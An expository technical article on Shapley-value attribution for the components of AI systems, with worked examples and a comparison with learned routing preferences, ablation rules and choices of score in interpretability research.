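# Shapley-value attribution for the components of AI systems, and how it compares with learned routing preferences

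## What the Shapley value measures and what a router's preference measures

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the result of a joint effort among its participants. Each participant's share is the amount by which the result improves when that participant joins, averaged over every order in which the group could have assembled. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain models' predictions, and they now also use it to work out how much each part of a language model, or each tool in a larger program, adds to the performance of the whole.

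Many of these systems also contain a router, which chooses which of the other parts will handle each input. Training and feedback shape its choices, which over time amount to a ranking: some parts get most of the work and others get almost none. This ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by Shapley value, partly because the two are produced in different ways. It may therefore be a poor measure of each part's worth, even though the numbers are already available.

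### Components, coalitions and the value function

To apply Shapley's rule, an analyst first chooses which parts of the system will receive a share. These components, called players in game theory, can be as small as a single neuron or as large as a complete language model in a system of several. Any subset of the components is a coalition. The value function, v(S), is the system's score when the components in coalition S are present and the rest are removed. The score might be the percentage of tasks solved or the probability that a model gives to the correct next word. The analyst also needs a rule for removing components, such as setting a component's output to zero or taking a tool off the menu, and changing either the removal rule or the score defines a different game.

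Textbooks usually set the value of the empty coalition at zero, but a model with no tools will still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. The components then share the full score minus the empty coalition's score. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) gives a small example from inside an attention head, a unit of a language model that passes information from some words to others. The three players are the head's query, key and value channels, which govern where the head draws information from and what it passes on. Each channel carries information either from the original prompt or from a contrasting one. The three shares add up to the score with all three channels on the original prompt minus the score with all three on the contrasting one.

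In 1953, Shapley asked how someone with interests at stake could put a figure on the prospect of having to play a game, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, still describes the result as an evaluation of a player's prospects. The formula also works for components without interests, such as attention heads, because it depends only on the value function v. But the 1953 paper explicitly assumes that gains are objective and transferable between players, that the players cooperate, and that v represents the game adequately. Parts of a computer program that share one test score meet the conditions on transfer and cooperation fairly easily. The main concern is whether v is adequate, because if the score leaves out cost, speed, or failures on untested tasks, the shares leave them out too.

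### The formula in two forms

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gave the version that is easiest to picture. Put the n players in a random order, with every order equally likely, and let them join one at a time. The change in v at the moment player i joins is i's marginal contribution to the coalition already assembled. The Shapley value φ is the average of that change:

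$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\right]$$

Here the sum runs over all n! orders π, and P_i(π) is the set of players ahead of i in the order π.

Most papers print an equivalent sum over coalitions, with N standing for the full set of components:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]\cdot\frac{(n-|S|-1)!\;|S|!}{n!}$$

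The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, as *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on computing the values faster, points out. The members of S can come before i in |S|! different orders, and the remaining components can follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The product of these two numbers, divided by the n! possible orders of all the components, gives the share. With three components, the empty coalition gets a weight of 1/3, each coalition of one gets 1/6, and the coalition of two gets 1/3. For any number of components, the weights add up to the same total for each coalition size.

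### Three components, worked through

Suppose a system has three components, A, B and C, and an analyst has measured the percentage of tasks it solves with each coalition of them. A alone solves 60%, B alone 60% and C alone 10%. A and B together solve 65%, A and C 75%, B and C 70%, and all three 86%. With no components, the system solves 0%. The components can be added in six orders, and each row of the table shows how much each component adds in one of those orders.

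| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 5 | 21 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 11 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 60 | 21 |
| B, C, A | 16 | 60 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 65 | 11 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 16 | 60 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 37 | 34.5 | 14.5 |

The sum over coalitions gives the same figures. For A, the sum is 1/3 of 60 (joining the empty coalition), plus 1/6 of 5 (joining B), plus 1/6 of 65 (joining C), plus 1/3 of 16 (joining both), which comes to 37.

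### The four axioms

The usual defence of averaging over orders, rather than doing something simpler, is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which *TopoSHAP* (2026) lists in the form now standard in machine learning. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, as 37, 34.5 and 14.5 add up to 86 in the example. Symmetry requires equal shares for two components that add the same amount to every coalition. The null player axiom gives zero to a component that never changes the score, whichever coalition it joins. Additivity requires shares to add up when scores do. For example, if the total score is a mathematics score plus a coding score, each component's share of the total must equal its share in mathematics plus its share in coding. Because of additivity (and its extension to scaling), an analyst can compute shares task by task and average them afterwards.

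Shapley's original list had three axioms because one of them covered both efficiency and the null player condition. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives this list and reports that several authors have since modified the value by starting from other axioms.

The proof that only one rule can satisfy the four conditions is short, and the example can illustrate it. Each coalition gets a piece, defined so that every v(S) is the sum of the pieces for S and for all the smaller coalitions inside it. The pieces for A, B and C alone are 60, 60 and 10. A and B together score 65, but their separate pieces add up to 120, so the piece for the pair is −55. A and C score 75, which is 5 more than 60 plus 10, so their piece is 5. B and C score exactly the sum of their separate scores, so their piece is zero. These six pieces add up to 80 and the full system scores 86, so the piece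 for all three together is 6.

Each piece is a game that has value only when all its members are present. The null player axiom gives nothing to components outside the piece, and symmetry and efficiency split its value equally among the members. Additivity makes a component's share of the whole game the sum of its shares in the pieces. For A, this is 60 − 55/2 + 5/2 + 6/3 = 37, as before. Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must therefore give the same shares. The pieces that belong to two or more components are the interactions. A negative interaction is redundancy, where components substitute for each other, and a positive one is synergy, where they do better together than their separate scores would suggest.

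In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) proved that it is enough to impose the axioms on the games that arise from v itself, by restricting it to smaller sets of players and then adding and subtracting the results. The pieces in the example are games of this kind. Neyman's result largely answers an objection that practitioners might reasonably raise to this argument, which is that such axioms apply to all possible games, while an engineer has only one system and one v.

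### Leaving one out

The leave-one-out score ranks components with much less computation. It is the drop in performance when one component is removed from the complete system. Without A the system falls from 86 to 70, so A scores 16. B scores 11 and C scores 21.

| Component | Score alone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 37 | 16 |
| B | 60 | 34.5 | 11 |
| C | 10 | 14.5 | 21 |

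C has moved from last place to first without becoming any better at solving tasks. A and B substitute for each other, so when either is removed, the other covers most of the loss and performance drops only slightly. A leave-one-out score is the sum of every piece the component belongs to, undivided, which for A is 60 − 55 + 5 + 6 = 16. The 55-point redundancy therefore counts in full against both A and B, while the Shapley value subtracts half of it from each. The redundancy does not involve C. The three leave-one-out scores add up to only 48, so the remaining 38 points of the system's performance are not credited to any component.

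The leave-one-out scores still correctly identify which single component to drop from this system. That component is B, and dropping it loses 11 points, whereas following the Shapley ranking would mean dropping C and losing 21. The leave-one-out scores can mislead when more than one component is dropped. Someone who added A's score of 16 to B's score of 11 might expect to lose 27 points by dropping both, but would actually lose 76.

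Economists encountered the same contrast long before anyone analysed the components of neural networks. Shapley compared his value with a competitive wage, under which each labourer earns what the last labourer adds when everyone else is already at work. This wage is effectively a leave-one-out score. He also described a market in which a matched pair of gloves sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two people each own a right glove and a third owns a left glove. A pair remains if either right glove is removed, so the owners of the right gloves both have a leave-one-out score of zero. A competitive market would also price right gloves at zero. The Shapley value gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents and the left-glove owner about 67 cents, because each right glove completes the pair in some orders of arrival.

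### From economics to machine learning

The Shapley value became popular in machine learning through SHAP, a method for explaining single predictions that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The players in SHAP are the input features, such as a loan applicant's age or income, and the value of a coalition is the model's expected output when only the features in that coalition are known. Three earlier methods, which Lundberg and Lee credit, had already applied Shapley's equations to predictions. Their paper added a proof that six existing explanation methods, some with no apparent link to game theory, all produce explanations of one additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values meet three conditions they considered desirable. One of these conditions is efficiency under another name. Another, which they called consistency,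 requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

The Shapley formula is the same for features and components, but the coalitions differ. Removing a feature changes the input and leaves the model intact, whereas removing a component changes the system itself. Each coalition of components is therefore in effect a different, incomplete system that has to be run and scored.

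### Routers and routing weights

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through only a few of them. In the usual design, described in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the router multiplies the token's internal representation by a learned matrix and adds a constant to get one score per expert. Only the k experts with the highest scores run. A softmax function exponentiates their scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives routing weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its weight. In the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 of 128 experts run for each token in each of 48 layers. GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32.

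Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the top two run. A softmax gate gives those two weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two get nothing. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also covers gates that skip the final rescaling and gates that use a sigmoid, a function that squeezes each score separately into the range from zero to one. With a sigmoid and rescaling, the same scores would give weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The size of a weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of gate the model has.

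A routing weight of this sort applies to only one token. Measuring the router's learned preference requires looking at how its weights or choices are distributed across the components over many inputs.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that this preference tracks contribution. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the training signal. The prediction error on a token depends only on the experts that ran, so with the selection held fixed, the router's gradient is exactly zero for the score of every expert that did not run. Developers usually add a load-balancing term to spread tokens more evenly, but that term depends on aggregate routing statistics and does not indicate whether a different set of experts would have done better on a given token.

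Measuring contribution requires an intervention. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removes one expert that was active at a token, runs the model again, and records how much the loss rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This gives a leave-one-out score, whereas Shapley values also need scores for whole coalitions of experts. *SHAPE* (2026), a paper on deleting surplus experts, observes that a mixture-of-experts model already works through coalitions, since a small set of experts handles each token. But the router picks those sets, and a full Shapley calculation also needs scores for sets that the router would never have picked.

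Routers also operate at a larger scale, where the components are whole models or tools. *RouteJudge* (2026) describes routing among language models as a trade-off between response quality, cost and delay, with easy queries going to cheap models. A component can therefore receive a large share of the traffic because it is cheap. OpenAI used a router of this kind in ChatGPT to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its training signals included how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

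Sometimes there is no separate router, and a language model, called the driver, decides which tool to call. A driver may have no routing weights that an outsider could inspect, but how often it picks each tool shows its preference. Armstrong (2026), in *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State*, recorded five drivers choosing among five tools, which were also language models. The drivers were tested on seven benchmarks, with 100 problems for each pairing of driver and benchmark. In the median pairing, the most-used tool received 65% of the requests. One driver, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, sent every problem from the coding benchmark BigCodeBench to the same tool.

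### Two different questions

Armstrong distinguishes two measures that are easy to confuse. The Shapley value measures what a component adds, on average, across the coalitions it could belong to. Learned preference measures where the system has learned to send its inputs, whether the analyst reads it from a driver's choices, averaged routing weights, or routing-state mass, which is the product of stored weights down a hierarchy of routers.

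A and B can do largely the same work. If a router choosing among A, B and C happened to favour A early on, it would keep getting good results from A and little feedback that would lead it to use B. It might end up sending 85% of tasks to A, 14% to C and 1% to B. B's Shapley value would still be 34.5. B's 1% share and its Shapley value would both be correct, because the Shapley value counts the coalitions in which B works without A, whether or not the router ever uses them.

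The two sets of numbers also differ in kind. Routing weights that form a distribution are never negative and add up to one. Shapley values add up to the score, and a component that tends to lower the score gets a negative value. Dividing each Shapley value by the total, as *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026) does when the total is not zero, gives 43% for A, 40% for B and 17% for C. These percentages are shares of the score, so B's 40% is no reason to send it 40% of the tasks. Comparing how the two methods rank the components is safer than comparing the percentages, though even a clear difference in rank does not show why the methods disagree. A component that gets almost no traffic may be weak, or the router may hardly have tried it, and a log of the router's choices can look the same in both cases.

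## Defining the game: components, removal rule and score

Before computing Shapley values, an analyst has to decide how to build and score the incomplete systems that the formula requires. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. They showed that three choices fully specify any such method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the effects, for example with Shapley values.

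For input features, the dataset usually determines the players. An analyst who attributes credit to parts of a network must also choose the players, because the same network can be divided into layers, heads or single neurons. Two analysts can correctly report different Shapley values for the same system if they use different components, removal rules or scores.

### How finely to divide the system

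Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, computed Shapley values for components at very different scales, including the neurons of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the 1,987 filters of a network that generates faces, and the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Dividing some components more finely gives more detail, but it can also change the shares of the components left whole.

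If the analyst lists A in the earlier example with A, B and C as two identical halves, the system stays the same. The effect on the shares depends on what one half of A can do without the other.

| How the analyst lists A | A in total | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 37 | 34.5 | 14.5 |
| Two halves that work only together | 29.7 | 43.2 | 13.2 |
| Two halves, either of which is enough | 44.3 | 25.8 | 15.8 |

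The effects of A and B overlap by 55 points, and whichever component starts working first gets the credit for the overlap. If A is split into two halves and needs both, B starts working before A in two out of three orders. If either half is enough, B starts first in only one order out of three. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether A is counted as one component or two. If each half supplied exactly half of A's effect in every coalition, splitting A would not change the shares.

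Merging A and B into one component also changes the scores. The pair gets 70.5 points instead of the combined 71.5 they got separately, and C gets 15.5. A sensible default is to divide the system at the level where someone will act on the result, so if an engineer can delete only whole experts, each expert would be a component.

Parts of the system that are not on the list also matter, because they stay switched on throughout. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) studied ten of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and then repeated the analysis with 26. The "empty" coalition therefore still had 134 heads switched on in the first game and 118 in the second. In each sentence of the task, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The score was the logit difference,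 the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Head 6 in layer 8 raised the score by 0.467 when added to the empty coalition in the ten-head game, but by only 0.017 in the 26-head game. Another head went from raising the score by 0.153 to lowering it by 0.299.

### What to put in a component's place

Ablation means removing a component from a network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the main ways to ablate parts of a neural network, listed in the first four rows below. The last two rows apply to larger components.

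| Removal rule | What takes the component's place |
|---|---|
| Zero | An output of zero |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of inputs |
| Resampling | The component's output on another input, drawn at random |
| Corrupted prompt | The component's output on an altered version of the same prompt |
| Default module | A simpler substitute, such as a small model |
| Shortened menu | Whatever the driver does when prompted again without the tool |

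Suppose a neuron's output varies between 9 and 11 and averages 10. Setting it to zero (zero ablation) removes about 10, whereas replacing it with its mean (mean ablation) removes only the variation of up to 1 in either direction. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this distinction for attention heads and concludes that the two rules measure different notions of importance. A head that mostly supplies a constant can look vital under zero ablation and worthless under mean ablation. In that paper's preliminary tests, mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so it is not automatically the better choice.

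Replacing a component's output with its output on a corrupted prompt removes even less. If the corrupted prompt differs only in its names, a head that handles grammar produces much the same output on both prompts and gets almost no credit. This is useful for narrow questions. However, Li and Janson point out that the two prompts usually have to match almost token for token, and that suitable pairs may be impossible to write for some tasks. The replacement also depends on the input, so it can leak information that the removal was meant to take away.

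When a default module replaces a removed component, the component's share measures its improvement over the default. If a large model solves 60% of tasks alone and the small model that replaces it solves 50%, the large model adds 10 points to the empty coalition rather than 60.

Tools raise a similar problem. If the analyst takes a tool off the menu and prompts the driver again, the driver can choose another tool or answer by itself, so the tool's share depends on how good those alternatives are. Leaving the tool on the menu but returning an error message defines a different game, in which the score also depends on how well the driver recovers from failures. In both cases the share depends on the driver as well as the tool. Drivers can also give different answers to the same prompt, so each menu needs several runs to distinguish a small change in the score from random variation.

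### Removing an expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, the analyst also has to decide how the router fills the place of a removed expert, if at all. In the layer described earlier, the four experts have router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router selects two. Normally experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The table shows what can happen when the analyst removes expert 1.

| Rule | Expert 2's weight | Expert 3's weight |
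|---|---|---|
| The router reassigns the place | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The place stays empty | 0.27 | does not run |
| The place stays empty and the router rescales the remaining weight | 1 | does not run |

All three rules are in use. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) lowered the removed expert's router score to the lowest in its layer, so that another expert took over. *From Observation to Intervention* leaves the place empty. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two empty-place rules while training Qwen3-30B-A3B to skip experts. Rescaling lowered accuracy, probably because it made the layer's output larger than the scale learned in pretraining. Dixit and colleagues describe their rule for Mixtral only as excluding the expert's contribution, which could mean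 any of the three.

The choice between reassigning a removed expert's work and leaving its place empty can decide the result. If the next expert in line does nearly the same work, reassignment makes the removed expert look dispensable, while leaving its place empty counts the whole loss. Reassignment is closer to what happens when an engineer permanently deletes an expert.

But reassignment does not work for small coalitions. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), which switches experts off by pushing their scores below all the others in the layer, notes that at least k experts must remain eligible, where k is the number that run for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight, so a coalition with five experts in a layer cannot be scored properly. The program would probably not report an error. The router would fill the other three places with removed experts, and the score would belong to a different coalition.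 The analyst can leave those places empty, which mixes two removal rules in one game, or skip the small coalitions, which no longer gives the standard Shapley value.

### States that never occurred in training

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each attention head adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers read. Zeroing a head changes this total even if the head is irrelevant to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that this change can push later components that do matter outside their normal operating range. The measured loss then includes damage to the rest of the network.

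Li and Janson distinguish two effects of a replacement value, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or combine with the remaining signals to produce a state that never occurred in training. An analyst measuring what a component contributes wants only the effect of deletion.

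Their proposed remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under different constants. On the task with the two names, the increase in loss for the median component of GPT-2 small under optimal ablation was 11% of the increase under zeroing, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. By this measure, spoofing accounted for most of the increase in loss under the usual rules.

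This problem probably affects Shapley values more than single removals. Shapley values give every coalition size the same total weight, so in a game with all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, half of the weight falls on networks with fewer than half of their heads. Optimal ablation does not fully solve this, because the best constant for one missing head may not be the best when seventy others are missing too, and finding new constants for every coalition would take a great deal of computation.

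*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example of small coalitions behaving oddly. In a Llama model with about three billion parameters, zeroing one group of heads reduced accuracy by only about 6%. Yet when every head outside that group was zeroed instead, the model kept about 70% of its accuracy. According to the paper, such results can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

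### Testing the removal

The first check is whether the code removes the intended component. An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head's slice after the mixing, which removes a little of every head's output. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common.

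*From Observation to Intervention* describes tests that take little compute and would catch many mistakes of this sort. When nothing is removed, the loss should match the model's standard loss, and it should return to that level after a removal ends. Removing an expert should also have a larger effect at tokens where it was active than at tokens where it was inactive.

Once the code is correct, the analyst can change the removal rule and check whether the ranking changes. Some published comparisons show similar results under different rules. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same group out of 24 in GPT-2 small ranked first in a test of factual recall under zeroing, mean ablation and swapped activations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five most important heads for school mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score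 by 40.6 with zeroing and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data.

Li and Janson's figures are less reassuring because they cover the whole ranking. Compared with the ranking from the corrupted prompt, mean ablation had a rank correlation of 0.83 and zeroing only 0.59, where 1 means an identical order. So the few most important components often stay the same when the removal rule changes, but the order further down is much less stable. All of these comparisons removed single components or fixed groups, and none tested Shapley values.

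The direct way to test whether Shapley values depend on the removal rule is to recompute them under a second plausible rule, with the same inputs and joining orders, and check whether any ranks or signs change. If that takes too much computation, the test can be tried on a game with ten of the components, which has only 1,024 coalitions. Aghilar and colleagues recommend justifying the chosen source of replacement values, trying other plausible sources, and reporting any sensitivity to the choice. When they changed the source in three games with input features, their measures of redundancy and synergy changed by a median of about 10% and 5%, respectively.

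### Choosing the score

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can miss the effect of removing a component. Huang found that GPT-2 small got 0% on simple additions and 99.5% on a task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. No removal can lower the 0% any further, and when accuracy is near 100%, a removal can make the model much less confident without changing any answers. The log-probability of the right answer, which is the negative of the loss, can still change in both cases.

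Accuracy can also distort the shares between those extremes. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference, another adds 1, and the model answers correctly once the total exceeds 1.5. The heads get 2 and 1 if the score is the logit difference. If the score is accuracy, the first head gets all the credit, because it is enough by itself and the second never changes the answer. If both heads added 1, the model would need both to answer correctly, so accuracy would show pure synergy even though the logit difference shows no interaction.

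The logit difference can also mislead, because it stays the same when a removal lowers the raw scores of both names equally, even if the model would now answer with some third word.

The choice of score also affects how much credit each component gets. Li and Janson scored each damaged network by how closely it reproduced the full model's predictions. They mention agreement with the correct answers as a common alternative. A component that causes a systematic error gains credit under the first score and loses credit under the second.

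For arithmetic, Dixit and colleagues used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. Squared error would have penalised a wrong digit in the millions far more heavily than a wrong digit in the units. For the network that generates faces, they treated every colour value of every pixel in 32 images as a separate score, which gave each filter a map of its effects. A positive value on the map means a higher colour value, not necessarily a better-looking face.

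Scores can cover one input or many, but averaging shares over a dataset makes opposite effects cancel out. Dixit and colleagues found neurons that helped a network recognise some digits and hurt it on others. Over all ten digits, such a neuron's average share could be near zero, like that of a neuron that does nothing.

A component's score on a single task cannot show that it specialises in that task. Removing the five heads that Huang selected for copying lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on fresh examples, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But removing them also hurt performance on addition, and the drop was 0.14 larger on copying. In a larger rerun, this difference fell to 0.06, and random sets of heads often showed one as large.

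Whatever the score, v(S) must depend only on which components are present. This is a problem for agents that work in sequence, because their order also matters. The value should also be measured by running the system with the other components removed. *SHAPE* instead calculates coalition values from counts of how often the router activates experts together, so its shares partly reflect the router's selection patterns.

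### A small game with every choice filled in

*Circuit Fingerprints* uses a game over an attention head's query, key and value channels that is small enough to specify completely. In a typical example, the original prompt is "The capital of France is" and the contrasting prompt is about Italy. Removing a channel means replacing its activations with those from the Italy prompt.

The method passes the words "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately and subtracts one final representation from the other to get a direction that separates the two answers. A coalition's score is how far the head's output points in that direction at the last token of the prompt. In the coalition with only the query and key channels, for example, the head has the same attention pattern as for the France prompt, but the content it passes on comes from the Italy prompt.

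There are eight coalitions, so no sampling is needed. The weights are the same as in the example with A, B and C. On the task with the two names, the query channel had the largest share in heads that write the right name to the output, and the key channel had the largest share in heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. The shares are measured relative to the contrasting prompt, so they leave out whatever the two prompts have in common. The score covers only the head's own output, so the shares do not show how much each channel changes the probability of the final answer.

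### What to publish with the values

Readers can interpret a set of Shapley values only if the analyst states the following:

- **Components:** the full list, the level of division, and everything that stayed on throughout, such as other heads, experts that run for every token, or the driver.
- **Model:** the exact version, including any compression. Dixit and colleagues, for instance, ran Mixtral with its weights reduced to 4 bits.
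- **Removal rule:** what takes the component's place, at which point in the network and at which tokens. Means and resampled values also need their source and the number of draws.
- **Experts and tools:** whether the router reassigns the place and rescales the weights, or whether the driver gets a new prompt, and how that prompt reads.
- **End points:** the scores of the empty coalition and the complete system, and how the analysis treats any coalition that cannot run.
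- **Score:** the formula, its unit, which direction is better, and whether the standard is the correct answer or the full model's answer.
- **Data:** the inputs, their number, the random seeds, and whether the same examples served both to select components and to measure them.
- **Averaging:** the weights given to coalitions and, if the analyst sampled them, how many.
- **Sensitivity:** how the ranking and the signs changed under at least one other removal rule.

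## Choosing how to average over coalitions

Once an analyst has chosen the components, the removal rule and the score, each component has a marginal contribution to every coalition it could join. In the example with A, B and C, component A adds 60, 5, 65 or 16 points, depending on which components are already present. The Shapley value is a weighted average of all four numbers, the leave-one-out score uses only the 16, and other measures use other weights. The right weights depend on what someone will do with the result.

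### The case for the Shapley average

Shapley values add up to the whole score. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls this property, known as efficiency, the critical one for explanation because it ties the shares to the quantity under study. The symmetry axiom, which requires equal shares for components that contribute equally to every coalition, is also hard to object to.

Additivity is harder to defend. Basteck and Huettner (2023) support the Shapley value, but even they concede in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* that this axiom has less normative appeal than the others. In 1985, however, the economist Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value can be derived without additivity. He kept efficiency and symmetry and added strong monotonicity, which requires that a component's share not fall if its marginal contribution to every coalition stays the same or rises.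 Lundberg and Lee's consistency condition is the same idea. Strong monotonicity implies that a component keeps its share if its marginal contributions do not change, whatever happens to the other components. This weaker condition, called marginality, is enough to prove the theorem together with efficiency and symmetry.

*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) gives a short proof that links the original game to simpler ones. Its method finds A's share in the example by using two extra games.

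| Coalition | Original game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 65 | 65 | 25 |
| A and C | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B and C | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| A, B and C | 86 | 91 | 51 |

All three components are interchangeable in the third game, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 17. C has the same marginal contributions in the second game as in the third (10, 15, 15 and 26), so it also gets 17 in the second. That leaves 74 points for A and B, which are interchangeable in the second game and get 37 each. A's marginal contributions are the same in the second game as in the original, so A's original share must also be 37, a result we reach without adding two games together.

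Strong monotonicity matters in practice if the shares determine payments, because a supplier who improves a component in every combination can be sure that the component's share will not shrink.

Basteck and Huettner also defend the Shapley value as resistant to manipulation. They replace additivity with the requirements that a group of players cannot raise its total share by moving credit around internally, or by lowering its own joint score while every other score stays the same. For any number of players except two, only the Shapley value meets these requirements along with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. A company that reports on its own model can manipulate the game, although the components themselves cannot. The guarantee assumes a fixed list of players, so an analyst can still split A into two interchangeable halves, which raised A's total from 37 to 44.3 in the earlier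 example.

Equal treatment and strong monotonicity do not single out the Shapley value, because the leave-one-out score and the Banzhaf value, described below, also satisfy both. Efficiency rules those two out. It requires the shares to add up to the total, which matters for dividing a budget but not for choosing which component to delete. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, describe efficiency as a normalisation step that people often regard as redundant when only the ranking matters.

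### What the numbers are for

Most criticism of Shapley-based explanation comes from research on input features, so some of it may not apply to components. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. They see little meaning in the sum of two games. They also show that if a model multiplies d features that are independent and average zero, the Shapley value gives each feature exactly 1/d of the prediction, even when one has a much larger value than the rest.

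Young's theorem answers the complaint about the axiom. It does not change the equal split, because it leads to the same value.

The equal split is easier to defend for components, which are either present or absent and have no magnitude. Suppose a system scores zero unless it has both a search tool and a solver. Giving each half the credit seems fair, but it does not help an engineer decide which one to improve. If the search tool succeeds 90% of the time and the solver then succeeds 50% of the time, the system solves 45% of tasks and each component gets 22.5 points. Raising the solver's success rate by ten percentage points would add 9 points to the score, while the same improvement to the search tool would add 5.

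Kumar and colleagues also object that a Shapley value averages many comparisons, whereas people who ask for an explanation usually have one particular comparison in mind. In their example, a model has a single input x and the output 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of zero and a variance of one. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is zero, so the Shapley value of x is 2. This person might conclude that a higher x would help, but the output is already at its maximum, and any change to x would lower it.

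This objection applies fully to components. Adding or removing A changes the score by 60, 5, 65 or 16 points, depending on the coalition, but never by 37, its Shapley value. A defender can fairly reply that the Shapley value divides credit and was never meant to predict the effect of a particular change, but in that case it should not be the main evidence for making that change.

### Credit for irrelevant features

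A different problem is that a feature with no bearing on a prediction can get credit while one that determines it gets none, as Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with two yes/no features in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is on. If the first is off, the model outputs 1.5 when the second is on and −0.5 when it is off.

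For an input with both features on, the output is 1, and changing the second feature does not change it. The table shows the average output, which SHAP uses as a coalition's score. The last column shows an alternative score, which is 1 if the known features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise.

| Known features | Average output | Output guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
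| Second | 1.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the average output as the score, the first feature adds 0.25 to the empty coalition and subtracts 0.25 when it joins the second, so its Shapley value is zero. The irrelevant second feature gets 0.25. With the alternative score, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets zero, as they should.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) argued against abandoning the values and proposed a new definition of the scores instead. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the misleading results to the value function used in SHAP. *Beyond Shapley Values* likewise argues that no averaging rule can correct a poorly chosen value function, and that the axioms don't specify how to choose one.

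The choice can greatly change feature rankings. Létoffé and colleagues compared rankings from SHAP with rankings based on the alternative score on eleven datasets, measuring their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower dataset and zero on images of handwritten digits. The two tools also used different approximation methods, so the value function may not explain the whole difference.

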